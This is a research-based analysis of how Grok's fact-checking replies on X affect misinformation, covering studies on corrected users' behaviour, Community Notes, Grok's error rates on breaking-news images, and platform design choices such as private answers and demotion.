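David Rand, one of the researchers, attributes the result to attention. People spend a relatively long time writing a tweet but retweet almost without thinking, so a distraction should affect their retweets more. Rand had expected a correction to make people think about accuracy, but it seems to have made them think about something else, perhaps their embarrassment. In earlier work by Rand and others, neutral reminders about accuracy improved what people shared, but those reminders didn't challenge anyone's post in public.

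The effects were slightly larger when the correction came from someone who seemed to belong to the user's own party. This suggests that hostility to the other party alone doesn't explain them. Embarrassment might, because people find criticism from their own side harder to dismiss. But the researchers inferred what people were thinking from what they shared. Annoyance could produce the same pattern, since an angry person can retweet partisan articles much faster than they can write a careful tweet.

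The experiment also differs from an exchange with Grok. It covered only political news on one platform, and the users thought a person was correcting them. According to 1cademy, the corrections came about 81 days after the original tweets, whereas people usually tag Grok within hours, while the conversation is still going. Users corrected by a stranger after almost three months may think the stranger has been searching their old posts for mistakes.

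There is some evidence that people react differently to a correction from an individual than to a Community Note. Kim, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Differential impact from individual versus collective misinformation tagging*, studied 7,733 Twitter users before and after they were corrected, either by a reply linking to a PolitiFact fact-check or by a note displayed on their post. After a reply, the share of users' news tweets that cited sources from the other political side fell by 1.0 percentage point, and users kept to slightly more familiar topics. There was no detectable fall in that share after a note.

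These corrections were not randomly assigned. Many of the users had been citing more unfamiliar sources just before the correction, and they might have returned to their usual ones anyway. But this probably isn't the whole explanation, because the people who got notes had also been citing more unfamiliar sources and didn't detectably return to their usual ones. The replies also differed from the notes in tone, readability and speed, any of which could have mattered. When Grok answers, no individual user writes the verdict, as with a note, but another user has chosen to challenge the post, as with the PolitiFact replies.

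### What authors post after a Community Note

The best evidence on longer-term behaviour comes from Community Notes. *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (Chuai, Renault and colleagues, 2026) followed 19,854 accounts for four weeks before and after a note appeared on one of their posts. The comparison group was similar posts whose notes X never displayed.

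On average, people posted as much after their first note as before, and there was no sign that the public correction made them more careful. The estimated change in posting was a fall of 0.1 percent, with a margin of error from a fall of 2.7 percent to a rise of 2.6 percent. The number of posts that an AI model classified as misleading rose by 3.8 percent in the first four days, but this could be due to chance.

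The quarter of accounts that had been posting the most misleading material reacted differently, posting 10.2 percent more after their first note than they otherwise would have. This result held after Chuai and colleagues adjusted for having compared 14 characteristics of the accounts and their corrections, one of which might have stood out by chance. These accounts also posted an estimated 8.3 percent more misleading posts, though the evidence for this is weaker. The misleading share of their posts didn't detectably change, so they seem to have posted more of everything.

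A second method put the increase at 1.3 misleading posts a week, or about five over four weeks. Suppose the owner of the flood photograph has one of these accounts and each extra misleading post gets 5,000 views. Those 25,000 views would offset most of the 35,000 that the note prevented in the earlier example. The note would probably still do more good than harm, because it also appeared in 215,000 later views of the photograph, but counting only the photograph's views would overstate the benefit.

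The increase was clearest for misleading posts that were neither political nor highly toxic, at 11.9 percent. The people posting them may have moved to subjects that attract fewer notes, or they may just have posted more of what they already did, since most posts in the study weren't very toxic.

This study is consistent with the Twitter experiment, since both found no average change in people's original posts. The experiment found harm in retweets, which Chuai and colleagues didn't count, so nobody yet knows whether displaying a note on someone's post has the same effect on what they repost.

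### Deleting the post

People who delete their own false posts do more to stop them spreading than most readers can. *Rumor Cascades* (Friggeri, Adamic and colleagues, 2014) is the best early study of this. It used Facebook data from July and August 2013 to examine what happened when someone commented on a photo carrying a rumour with a link to Snopes. People were 4.4 times as likely to delete their share of a false rumour if it had received such a comment. The study compared shares of the same rumours, so the difference wasn't simply due to some rumours being more embarrassing than others.

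People who received a Snopes link may still have differed from those who didn't, for instance by having more attentive friends. But the links were associated with a smaller rise in deletions when the rumour was true, which suggests that people were responding to the fact-check's verdict as well as to the attention.

Many of the rumours kept spreading despite Snopes comments, and some large ones collected hundreds of them. Friggeri and colleagues found that resharing of a false rumour dipped after the first comment, but about 52 percent of the further shares they tracked from those posts came after it. They suggest that people either didn't notice the comment or ignored it.

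The corrections were also rare. In large chains of sharing, only about one in 290 shares of a false rumour received a Snopes comment. At that rate, about 346 of a rumour's 100,000 shares would receive one. If the comments raised the deletion rate for those shares from 3 percent to 13 percent, people would delete about 35 more of them, which would hardly slow the rumour.

On X, people can delete their own posts, which removes them for everyone. In the 2024 data from Chuai and colleagues, authors had deleted 17.3 percent of posts with displayed notes and 9.8 percent of those without. The published version, *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on X (formerly Twitter)* (Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues, 2026), estimates that a displayed note raises the odds of deletion by 94.3 percent. Odds are the ratio of deleted posts to surviving ones, so this increase would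 raise a 9.8 percent probability of deletion to about 17.4 percent. At that rate, roughly one displayed note in 13 leads to a deletion that wouldn't otherwise have happened.

In the flood example, the post received 215,000 views after the note appeared. If one author in 13 deleted such a post as soon as the note appeared, that would prevent about another 16,000 views per post on average. The drawback is that deletion also removes the note, so someone who saw the photograph in the morning and returned in the evening would not find the correction.

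Nobody seems to have measured whether AI replies make people delete their posts, though even a small effect would matter. The posts at the top of the threads in Mei and colleagues' study had a median of 39,304 views. If a quarter of those views were still to come, raising the chance of immediate deletion by one percentage point would prevent about 98 views on average. The earlier rough estimate of how a request affects ranking was only about 50 extra views. A displayed note raises the chance of deletion by more than seven points, but it appears on the post itself, whereas someone with hundreds of replies may never notice the one from Grok.

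### Followers mostly stay

People who are corrected in public seem to have little reason to fear losing followers, though that fear could lead them to delete the post or check the next one. Bobek and Pröllochs (2025), in *Community Fact-Checks Do Not Break Follower Loyalty*, tracked daily follower counts for 2,142 accounts around 3,516 posts from 2024. They estimated that a displayed note raised follower growth by 0.01 percentage points a day, or ten followers a day for an account with 100,000. The margin of error for an account that size runs from a loss of 140 followers a day to a gain of 160.

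The study also helps explain why accounts can appear to benefit from notes on their posts. Among authors whose notes were displayed, average follower growth rose from 0.24 to 0.37 percent a day after posting. But growth also rose among authors whose notes stayed hidden, from 0.19 to 0.30 percent. Most of the new followers probably came because of the attention to the post and would have come without the note.

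Larger accounts grew slightly more slowly when the note appeared on the same day as the post, by 0.08 percentage points a day, but they showed no lasting loss of followers. Bobek and Pröllochs suggest that people often follow an account because they share its politics or feel attached to its owner, and a false post doesn't change that. If a note that every viewer can see drives away so few followers, an AI reply with a few dozen views is unlikely to drive away more.

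### Attacks on the person who asks

People who correct others also risk being personally attacked, and tagging Grok may reduce that risk. *Using Grok to Avoid Personal Attacks While Correcting Misinformation on X* (Caramancion, 2026) compared 50 corrections that invoked Grok with 50 that users made in their own words. The corrections covered five subjects, including vaccines and claims that mass shootings were staged. Within 24 hours, 36 of the 50 people who used their own words had received at least one personal attack, such as an insult to their intelligence, compared with none of the 50 who invoked Grok.

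The real difference is probably smaller. Even in a random sample, finding no attacks in 50 cases would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 6 percent, and this sample wasn't fully random. Caramancion searched for false posts by hand, collected the corrections beneath them, and drew ten of each kind per subject from those. The paper doesn't mention a second person checking which replies counted as attacks.

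The study's criteria for including corrections may also have favoured Grok. Each correction needed at least one reply, and the paper doesn't specify whether Grok's own answer to the user who tagged it counted. If it did, some users in the Grok group may have had no human replies, and so no chance of being insulted. The Grok group also included people who only asked whether a claim was true, which is less confrontational than telling someone they are wrong. The study looked for attacks on the user, so an insult aimed at Grok wouldn't have counted.

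The attacks could come from anyone in the thread, so the study doesn't show how the person who made the false claim felt about Grok's involvement. It does suggest that some people may tag Grok because it feels safer than arguing. If so, people who would otherwise have said nothing add activity under the original post by tagging Grok.

### Whether a machine provokes less than a stranger

A reply from Grok probably provokes the person who posted the claim somewhat less than the same words from a stranger would. If people's retweets got worse because they were embarrassed, a machine's reply should have a smaller effect, since few people worry about looking bad to Grok. The people in Kim and colleagues' study also reacted less to a note than to another user's reply.

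The difference may be small, though, because Grok replies only when a user asks it to. The person who posted the flood photograph and everyone else in the thread can see that another user doubted it. Some requests are openly mocking, which may make Grok's answer feel like part of the attack.

A machine's corrections may also provoke people less because they are easier to ignore. Martel and colleagues had some of their accounts follow users and like three of each user's tweets the day before correcting them. When the account seemed to share the user's politics, this made the user 6.6 percentage points more likely to respond to the correction. Most of the extra responses seem to have come from people resisting it. When the account supported the other party, about 18 percent of the corrections couldn't be delivered, compared with 4 to 6 percent in the other groups, probably because many users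 had blocked the account. Grok's impersonal answers may lead fewer people to argue, but also fewer to reconsider.

No published field experiment appears to have sent AI-written replies to a random selection of misleading posts and then tracked how the posters behaved. Li and Bakker submitted AI-written notes to the live Community Notes system, but they measured how contributors rated the notes, not what the posters did afterwards.

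X could fill part of this gap by running the experiment suggested earlier, turning off Grok's answers under a random half of the posts that users question, and tracking what the posters deleted, posted and reposted over the next month. Researchers would have to post the same correction from a labelled AI account and from an ordinary user's account to compare how people react to a machine and to a stranger. They would need many more people than the 2020 experiment, which found effects of only 1 to 3 percent. Detecting a difference half as large takes about four times as many people.

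Such an experiment could also avoid some of the deception in the earlier one. Martel and colleagues hid from users that the accounts were automated and never told them afterwards, partly because a public explanation would have exposed the users as having shared false news. A labelled AI account wouldn't have to pose as a person, and volunteers could post the other half of the corrections under their own names.

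## Wrong verdicts and doubts about true posts

The calculations so far assume that the original post is false and that the AI reply identifies it as false. But about half of the posts that people ask Grok about are probably true, and Grok gets a substantial share of its verdicts wrong, especially on pictures of breaking news.

### How often fact-checkers agree with Grok

In the most direct test, Renault and colleagues hired three professional fact-checkers to rate posts that Grok and Perplexity had already assessed. In the latest version of the study, from September 2026, the fact-checkers rated 188 posts as true, false or uncertain. Wack and Warren report that verdicts from Grok-3, a model from early 2025, matched a fact-checker's 57.9 percent of the time. The fact-checkers agreed with one another 59.3 percent of the time.

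There is no verified set of correct labels for these posts, so a fair test is whether Grok disagrees with professional fact-checkers more than they disagree with each other. Suppose each fact-checker picks the right label 75 percent of the time and otherwise picks one of the other two at random. Two of them will both be right on 56.3 percent of posts (0.75 × 0.75) and make the same mistake on another 3.1 percent, so they will agree about 59.4 percent of the time, almost exactly the rate the study found. Even a bot that was always right would agree with such a fact-checker on only 75 percent of posts. To reach 57.9 percent agreement, it would have to be right about 73 percent of the time.

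Human fact-checkers probably disagree most about unclear posts, where choosing "uncertain" instead of "false" does little damage. If Grok makes confident errors on easy posts more often than they do, its mistakes could be worse than its agreement rate suggests.

An earlier version of the study, based on 100 posts, was less favourable to the bots. Renault and colleagues found that Grok agreed with the fact-checkers 54.5 percent of the time and Perplexity 57.7 percent, while the fact-checkers agreed with each other 64.0 percent of the time. The versions of Grok that developers can use directly did better than the public bot. The newer result comes from more posts, but its margin of error is still about 7 percentage points either way, so Grok-3 could have been somewhat worse than a professional fact-checker or slightly better.

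In 13.6 percent of cases, one of the two bots called a post true and the other called it false. At least one must have been wrong each time, so their average error rate was at least 6.8 percent, before counting any mistakes they shared.

Comparing the bots with Community Notes suggests more errors. *As Social Media Scales Back Fact-Checking, Can Technologies Fill the Gap?* (Glauser, 2026) reports that the bots judged 21 to 28 percent of the posts that notes called misleading to be true. But a post can be both true and misleading, like a real photograph of a flood posted without saying it is three years old. In their own 2026 data, Wack and Warren examined 171 displayed notes on posts that Grok had called true. They found that 57.3 percent of the notes disputed the post's central claim, while 37.4 percent objected to its framing, missing context, outdated information or a minor detail. If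 the same split applied to the older figures, Grok or Perplexity would have directly contradicted the note on about 12 to 16 percent of posts.

### Pictures and breaking news

Chatbots have a serious weakness with images of very recent events, which average accuracy figures don't show. In February 2026 Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, began asking several chatbots neutrally worded questions about claims just before it published its own articles on them. It recorded 39 major errors in five months. Grok made 26 of them, alone or with other chatbots, and about four fifths involved a picture or video. For instance, Grok mistook a video of a fire in Saudi Arabia for one in Tel Aviv, and accepted an AI-generated picture of burning ambulances as real.

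Full Fact doesn't give the total number of questions, so nobody can calculate an error rate from the 39 errors. It tested Grok 4, ChatGPT 5 and three Gemini models through the companies' developer services. Google objected that the Gemini models were out of date and that its consumer product consistently debunked the same claims when the company retried them. OpenAI objected that Full Fact had given the models links to social media posts rather than the image files. A model that couldn't open the picture would have based its answer on the surrounding text alone. X didn't respond.

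Guessing from the text may be a problem even when Grok can see the picture. Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute, a journalism organisation, says in ASL19's *Grok Amplifies Misinformation* (2026) that Grok guesses what an image shows partly from the words in the question. He advises against asking "Is this real?", which is how many people phrase their requests. ASL19, a group that works on Iran, gives the example of an AI-generated video of falling missiles. Grok called it real footage of Iranian strikes on Israel when asked in English, but linked it to Gaza when asked in Arabic.

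These tests overrepresent images. Wack and Warren found that only 5 percent of the requests Grok answered were about whether a picture or video was authentic, while 89.8 percent were about whether a stated claim was true. But their search phrases didn't include "is this real", so they probably missed many questions about images. The share of questions about images must also rise during a war.

### The ruined airport

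One of the clearest cases of Grok's answers supporting a false claim comes from June 2025, in the first days of the war between Israel and Iran. An X user posted an AI-generated video that supposedly showed Ben Gurion airport in Tel Aviv destroyed, and it reached more than 6.8 million views. The user said the video was real and challenged people to check it with Grok. He then tagged Grok, which called the video "likely fabricated".

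According to DFRLab, a research group that investigates online disinformation, users tagged Grok 353 times about the video and received 312 answers. Before a Community Note appeared, 31 percent of the answers confirmed that the video showed damage at Tel Aviv's airport. Grok sometimes confirmed and denied the damage within the same minute. Some answers placed the airport in Beirut, Gaza or Tehran, and some quoted text that didn't appear in the video.

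Someone who wanted to believe the video could therefore find an answer that supported it and share a screenshot of only that answer. Challenging people to use Grok may also have made the user look confident and honest to those who never read the replies.

Suppose that a wrong answer adds as much false belief as a right one removes. If 31 percent of the answers are wrong, every 100 views remove 69 × c of false belief and add 31 × c. The net benefit is 38 × c, which cuts the average value of c by 62 percent. With b equal to the original c, the break-even point for one median reply falls from 44 extra views to about 17. If 50 percent of the answers are wrong, the reply has no net benefit. Still, 312 answers with 44 views each would have had fewer than 14,000 views in total, about 0.2 percent of the video's audience, so the video's own reach mattered far more than Grok's answers.

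The note improved Grok's answers. Grok began citing it within about a minute of the note's first known appearance and used it 67 times as evidence that the video was fake, though a few answers still treated the video as real.

DFRLab collected about 450,000 of Grok's posts from 12 to 15 June 2025 and used GPT-4.1 to pick out the roughly 130,000 about the conflict. The researchers didn't check all of these for accuracy, and their evidence of errors comes from a few threads that they read closely. Grok did well in another thread, where it consistently said in more than 170 answers that it couldn't verify a rumour that an Iranian general was an Israeli agent.

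### What newer models score

Grok-3 and the version that answered questions about the airport are now old, and newer models do better on many tests. But the tests with the best scores differ from checking a photograph on X. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) tested 11 chatbots, including Grok and Perplexity, on ten false claims then circulating online. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) tested models over 14 days on factual questions about emerging news. *NewsBench* (2026) checked whether evidence supported the factual claims in chatbots' answers about the news. *SciTrue* (2026) describes a system that entered a competition for checking scientific claims.

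| Source | Models | Result |
|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard | 11 chatbots, including Grok and Perplexity, January 2026 | Repeated false claims more than 28% of the time |
| *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* | GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Gemini 3 Flash and others | 88.1% correct on average; more than 90% for each of the top four |
| *NewsBench* | Grok 4.3 | 57.1% of answers passed |
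| *NewsBench* | ChatGPT with GPT-5.5 | 91.1% of answers passed |
| *SciTrue* | A combination including GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5 | 96.2% on the development set |

In August 2026 NPR and NewsGuard also asked chatbots 30 questions based on recent false narratives from China, Iran and Russia. The chatbots did "surprisingly well", according to NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026).

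AI can now check many written claims reliably, but Grok seems to lag behind. The gap between 57.1 and 91.1 percent comes from testing both models on the same prompts with web search available. This gap probably overstates how often Grok gives the wrong verdict, since an answer can reach the right conclusion and still contain an unsupported claim. X doesn't say which version of Grok writes a given reply, and a public bot that has to answer in about a minute may do less research than a model running at its highest setting.

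### Grok does better after someone else has checked

Even a good model needs evidence, which may be scarce in the first hours after an event. Researchers led by Matthew DeVerna gave 15 models more than 6,000 claims that PolitiFact had checked and asked them to predict which of its six ratings each had received. *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*, from Stanford's Tech Impact and Policy Center, reports that the models did poorly alone and that web search helped only some of them. When the researchers supplied summaries of relevant PolitiFact articles, the best setup scored 0.90 on a scale from 0 to 1, up from 0.27.

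That is a bit like giving a student the marking scheme, and choosing among six ratings is harder than choosing between true and false. But something similar happens on X. When Full Fact repeated its questions after publishing, every model that had been wrong about a fake picture of a Ryanair window gave the right answer. Some other answers didn't improve, and Grok still treated a fake picture of a human chain around an Iranian power plant as real.

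An AI reply posted within a minute can reach people before most of them have shared the post, but it may also come before anyone has established the facts. The typical request comes several hours after the post, when Grok has more information to use, but in a fast-moving war the facts may still be unclear by then.

### When the post is true and Grok is wrong

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, a missile hit a girls' school in the Iranian city of Minab. Genuine footage of the aftermath spread on X, and people asked Grok about it. *Iran, Pakistan, Kabul?* (Chandra, 2026) found that Grok told some of them it showed a 2014 Taliban attack in Peshawar, Pakistan. When a user objected that the 2014 news footage looked different, Grok replied that the two matched exactly. It told others that the video came from a 2021 attack in Kabul, and still others that it was recent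 and from Minab.

These answers supported a false claim already in circulation. The German broadcaster DW confirmed that the video was genuine and quoted a viral post saying it was from Peshawar. According to RTÉ's *Grok spreads Iran misinformation after Musk backs it for fact-checking*, some users were arguing that the strike had never happened and that the footage was propaganda. RTÉ also suggests that false posts on X may have shaped Grok's answers, in which case Grok was repeating a rumour to people who had asked it to check that rumour.

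Yet Grok also cited Factnameh, a Persian-language fact-checking outlet that traced key footage to the school. ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026) reports that Grok mentioned the outlet 147 times on the day of the strike and 214 times the next day. Those counts cover all of Grok's mentions of Factnameh, not only those in answers about the school, and don't show how many answers were right. The version of events a user got seems to have depended on when and how they asked.

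Extra views of the school video would have spread accurate information. The harm came from people reading the AI reply, which is the reverse of the usual worry about amplification. A large audience for Grok's answers makes this kind of mistake worse, although it would help if the post were false and the verdict right.

Such errors can also harm people who post accurate content. In August 2025, RTÉ reports, Grok misidentified an authentic photograph of a malnourished girl in Gaza as an old picture from Yemen, and people publicly accused a French politician of spreading disinformation for sharing it.

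### About half of questioned posts may be true

Wack and Warren wanted to know how often people doubt true claims. In their sample from early 2026, Grok gave a clear verdict on 19,042 posts and called 51.4 percent of them true. The share was similar in every subject, from 49.4 percent for religion and identity to 58.3 percent for science and climate.

Grok judged 40.0 percent of all posts true and 37.9 percent false, with the rest receiving mixed or declined verdicts. Posts it judged false drew more requests on average, so "true" made up 46.9 percent of clear verdicts when each request is counted separately.

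All of these are Grok's own verdicts, which could be wrong. To check them, Wack and Warren had a Perplexity model judge a sample of the same posts without seeing Grok's answers. Where it could reach a verdict, it agreed with 84.2 percent of Grok's "true" verdicts and 79.8 percent of its "false" ones. Applying those rates to 1,000 posts with clear verdicts gives this rough picture:

| | Perplexity would call the post accurate | Perplexity would call it inaccurate |
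|---|---|---|
| Grok says true (514 posts) | 433 | 81 |
| Grok says false (486 posts) | 98 | 388 |

On this estimate, about 53 percent of the posts are accurate, which is close to Grok's own figure. Grok wrongly accepts 81 of the 469 inaccurate posts (17 percent) and wrongly rejects 98 of the 531 accurate ones (18 percent). The true error rates may be lower, because some of the disagreements must be Perplexity's mistakes, or higher, because both models may have relied on the same bad source.

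If 17 percent of the answers under false posts are wrong, and each does as much harm as a right answer does good, the average value of c falls by about 35 percent. The earlier best estimate of 0.05 becomes about 0.033, so replies still do some good on average before amplification. The number of extra views needed to cancel a median reply falls from 138 to 90 if b is 0.016, and from 29 to 19 if b is 0.077.

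Readers have few ways to tell which answers to trust. Only 30.4 percent of Grok's answers named a source or gave a link. Another 59.8 percent referred vaguely to reports or searches, and the rest gave no evidence.

### Why Community Notes can't confirm a post

Only 3.3 percent of the questioned posts had a displayed note. The share was 7.0 percent for posts Grok called false and 1.6 percent for posts it called true, so contributors and Grok tend to agree, at least loosely.

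A low figure for true posts matters even though those posts don't need correcting, because people who wrongly doubt them have a false belief. Contributors on X can write and rate notes that could correct this belief by explaining that a post is not misleading, but the scoring code doesn't allow X to display them. Two rules in the code can promote a note for display, and both apply only to notes written to flag a post as misleading. The rules for rejecting notes apply to both kinds of note.

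Contributors wrote 2,981 confirming notes on the questioned posts, 27.3 percent of all the notes on those posts. X displayed none of the confirming notes, although they received a larger share of helpful ratings than notes calling a post misleading, 60.6 percent compared with 50.0 percent. They still might not have passed, because the helpful ratings may have come mostly from one side.

X stopped giving confirming notes a status in March 2022, saying that raters often found them unnecessary. The ratings don't support this explanation very well. When raters marked confirming notes unhelpful in 2022, they gave "not needed" as a reason 11.2 percent of the time, compared with 49.4 percent for correcting notes. X later began rating confirming notes again, and its guide describes a plan to let them count as helpful, but they still can't appear on posts.

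Professional fact-checkers rarely confirm claims. Wack and Warren calculated that only about 8 percent of verdicts from 39 organisations were "true". The exception was Wisconsin Watch, which answers questions from its readers and rated 73.7 percent of the claims it checked true. Grok also answers whatever people ask, which probably explains why its verdicts are much more balanced between true and false.

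### Extra views of true posts

Because so many questioned posts are true, total amplification overstates the spread of falsehoods. If 1,000 requests each bring the original post 100 extra views, about 47,000 of the 100,000 extra views go to posts that Grok rated true. Counting all 100,000 as harm nearly doubles the real figure.

Those 47,000 views may even do some good. If an extra view of a true post adds as much true belief as an extra view of a false one adds false belief, the 47,000 add almost as much true belief as the other 53,000 add false belief. The benefit may still not make up for the harm, because a false belief about a vaccine can do more damage than a correct belief about a football transfer can offset.

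However, true posts don't make any particular false post less harmful. The same number of extra views would cancel the benefit of the AI reply to the flood photograph, whether or not people also ask about accurate posts. True posts improve the case for AI replies only when the replies' effects are added up across the whole platform.

Extra views of a true post can still do harm if the post misleads, as an undated photograph of an old flood might.

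### Whether posts without a label seem truer

Corrections can also affect how people judge posts that nobody has corrected. Pennycook, Bear, Collins and Rand (2020), whose work Wack and Warren cite, found that when some false headlines carry warnings, people become more likely to believe the false headlines without warnings. They called this the implied truth effect, because readers may assume that a headline without a warning has been checked and found true.

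In one experiment with 1,568 people, participants who saw no warnings were willing to share 29.8 percent of the false headlines. Participants who saw warnings on some false headlines were willing to share 16.1 percent of those, but 36.2 percent of the false headlines without warnings. Labeling some true headlines as verified removed this increase in willingness to share false headlines without warnings, apparently because participants no longer took a missing label as a sign that a headline was true.

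In that experiment, a warning reduced sharing of a false headline by 13.7 percentage points but raised sharing of each unlabelled false headline by 6.4 points. If those effects stayed constant, warnings would reduce total sharing of false headlines only if they covered at least 32 percent of them. Notes cover 7.0 percent of the posts that Grok called false, so on that assumption they would be counterproductive.

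But the implied truth effect should shrink when labels are rare. By Grok's verdicts, 48.6 percent of questioned posts are false. Notes appear on 7.0 percent of the false posts and 1.6 percent of the true ones, so a post without a note still has a 47.2 percent chance of being false. A reader who knew these figures would barely trust a post more because it lacked a note. If notes covered half of all false posts and no true ones, a post without a note would have about a 32 percent chance of being false, and the missing note would be a good reason to trust it more. The effect may therefore grow as AI writers get more notes displayed, until coverage is high enough for the notes' direct benefit to outweigh it.

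AI replies probably cause less of this problem, because Grok answers only when someone asks and few people would draw conclusions from a missing reply. Glauser reports that in a later study of more than 14,000 Americans, warning labels reduced belief in false headlines by nearly 28 percent and sharing by about 25 percent. Those figures cover only false headlines, so they don't rule out a change in how people see other content.

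### Whether fact-checks make people doubt true news

Constant fact-checking might also make people more sceptical of everything. Hoes, Aitken and colleagues (2024) tested this in survey experiments with 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. Fact-checks, media literacy tips and news coverage of misinformation all reduced belief in false claims, but also made factual information seem less credible.

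Even a small loss of trust in true posts could matter, because most people see far more true news than false. Suppose someone sees 95 true posts and 5 false ones. If fact-checks lower the chance of believing each false post by 10 percentage points, they prevent half a false belief on average. If they also lower the chance of believing each true post by 1 point, they make the person wrongly doubt almost one true post on average. These numbers are invented, but they show why a study that tests only false claims can't measure the overall effect of fact-checks.

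People may also have more room to improve at recognising true news than false news. In a 2025 meta-analysis of 67 articles, which Wack and Warren cite, Pfänder and Altay found that people were worse at recognising true news. Fact-checks that confirm accurate claims can strengthen belief in them, as Wack, Allan and colleagues found in their study of posts about the Olympics.

Grok may cause less general distrust than a service that only debunks, since it confirms about half of the posts it gives a clear verdict on. When Wack and Warren surveyed 1,000 American adults in September 2026, the median respondent guessed that Grok answers "true" between 45 and 54 percent of the time. People who expect this have little reason to treat a request for Grok's verdict as evidence that a post is false.

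This advantage depends on Grok confirming posts correctly and not rejecting too many true ones. In the experiment with ChatGPT 3.5, people became less likely to believe true headlines that the AI had wrongly labelled false, according to *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*. Grok's mistakes could have the same effect on X, and a wrong answer about one photograph may also make readers doubt the next genuine photograph. No experiment has yet tested this by tracking Grok's readers for weeks.

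## Design choices that limit the spread of the corrected claim

Some ways of limiting amplification work only if the verdict is right, while others work whether the post is true or false. This difference matters because of Grok's error rates. Very few studies have tested these design choices on AI replies, so most of the evidence comes from Community Notes, messaging apps and Meta's fact-checking programme.

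### On the post, or in private

The third premise of the worry is that many of the extra viewers never see the AI reply. This would no longer be true if X showed the reply on the original post. X could put a short AI answer where a Community Note would go, then replace it with a note once contributors approved one.

Notes halve a post's reposts after they are displayed, but Renault and colleagues estimate that they reduce its total reposts by only 16 to 21 percent because they arrive late. Users typically ask Grok to verify a post about six hours after it goes up, when nearly half of its reposts are still to come. An AI answer could appear about a minute after the first request. If people responded to it as they do to a note, it would cut total reposts by almost a quarter.

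The drawback of putting an answer on the post itself is that a wrong one would reach the same large audience. Few people saw any one of Grok's 312 answers about the video of the ruined airport, but if X had put a wrong one on the post, millions might have seen it. A safer option is to attach a link to a relevant news article instead of a verdict. According to research cited in *Community Moderation and the New Epistemology of Fact Checking on Social Media*, suggested articles reduced belief in misleading posts, and intention to repost them, about as much as notes did.

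Answering privately also avoids spreading the claim, because it adds nothing to the thread. Messaging apps have offered private fact-checks for years. A WhatsApp user can forward a suspicious message to a tip line, an account run by a fact-checking organisation, and receive any matching fact-check. LINE, a messaging app popular in Taiwan and Japan, has a single official account for this rather than one for each organisation, according to *How can we combat online misinformation?* (2022).

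Kazemi, Garimella and colleagues (2021), in *Tiplines to Combat Misinformation on Encrypted Platforms*, compared messages sent to a WhatsApp tip line during India's 2019 election with those in large public groups. The tip line covered the most popular content well, and most of that content reached it before appearing in the groups. Fact-checkers can therefore still get early warning from private requests. The study didn't test whether the answers changed anyone's mind.

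A private fact-check answer helps only the people who ask for it. *WhatsApp Tiplines and Multilingual Claims in the 2021 Indian Assembly Elections* (2025) cites an estimate that up to 13 percent of the images in large public groups during the 2019 election were false or misleading. In *Can WhatsApp Benefit from Debunked Fact-Checked Stories to Reduce Misinformation?*, Reis, Melo and colleagues (2020) found that people in Brazilian and Indian groups kept sharing misinformation after fact-checkers had debunked it. They proposed that WhatsApp flag such content without breaking its encryption. A phone could store digital fingerprints of debunked images and compare incoming pictures with them. This would put the correction next to the claim, though only for images that someone had already checked.

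On X, a private answer would not reach the other readers of the thread. The median reply gets 44 views, so if one of them is the asker's, a private answer loses 43. At the earlier best estimate of c = 0.05, those 43 views would have removed about 2.2 believers. To cancel that benefit, the public exchange would have to bring the original post 134 extra views if b is 0.016, or 28 if b is 0.077. The choice is close for a typical reply, but if 100,000 people would have seen the reply, a private answer would lose nearly all the benefit.

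Private requests can also help get a note written. On Facebook, Instagram and Threads, users can choose "Request Community Note" from a post's menu, according to Meta's *Community Notes*. X could similarly forward questions that users ask Grok privately to its AI note writers, without publishing them as replies.

### Keeping requests out of the ranking

The second premise is that requests and AI replies affect the For You feed. X could keep them public but prevent this effect by leaving them out of its ranking model's training data and the asker's engagement history. People asking whether the flood photograph was real would then not raise its ranking.

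Ranking posts without counting fact-check requests as engagement looks easy to build. Wack and Warren found thousands of requests a day by searching for four phrases, and a small language model could catch many of the rest. X's ranking already ignores predicted replies to posts that solicit them. The downside would also be small, because X wouldn't need to judge whether the post was true. An accurate post that people questioned would lose a little reach, but only the reach that came from the questions.

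The benefit is uncertain, though. One request might bring a post about 50 extra views through training, according to the earlier rough estimate, but X has since made replies matter less except between friends. Some people would also write "fake" instead of tagging Grok, and X would still count that reply.

Researchers who studied X users' values have also built a browser extension that reorders a person's feed according to the values they say they hold. The reordering would make every angry reply less influential, including fact-check requests. But Epstein warns that it could produce feeds that mostly echo people's own tastes, according to Stanford HAI.

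### Demoting the post after a verdict

A platform can go further and show a post to fewer people once someone has judged it false. Outside the United States, Meta does this when one of its partner fact-checkers rates a post false, altered or partly false. In *How fact-checking works*, Meta promises to "dramatically reduce" the distribution of false and altered posts and to reduce that of partly false posts less. It also stops recommending the rated post in places such as Explore and Reels, according to its *Penalties for sharing fact-checked content*. If an account repeatedly posts false or altered content, Meta moves all its posts lower in the feed for 90 days, and pages, groups and websites lose the ability to earn money.

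Meta has dropped most of these design choices in the United States, where it replaced its fact-checking programme with Community Notes. According to Tech Policy Press' *Oversight Board Flags Human Rights Risks in Meta's Global Community Notes Rollout*, Meta confirmed to its Oversight Board that users get no strikes for posting something that receives a note, and that a note doesn't affect a post's distribution or monetisation.

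By September 2026 Meta was testing Community Notes in 16 Latin American countries, and it plans to end fact-checking there once it is confident that notes work. The Oversight Board urged Meta to keep both (The Straits Times, *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes*, 2026).

The change also affects which posts get corrected. Indicator's *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking* looked at Instagram posts that the American bureau of the news agency AFP had fact-checked since April 2025. Only 3.0 percent had a note, compared with 20.5 percent for X's programme. A false post that would once have received a label and a demotion now usually gets neither.

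Grok's verdicts would be a poor basis for demotion. In the earlier estimate for 1,000 posts with clear verdicts, Grok rated 486 posts false, but about 98 of those posts were accurate. If demotion took 10,000 views from each of the 486, it would prevent about 3.9 million views of false posts and about 1 million views of true ones. Demotion based on these verdicts would also give people a reason to ask Grok leading questions under posts they wanted to suppress.

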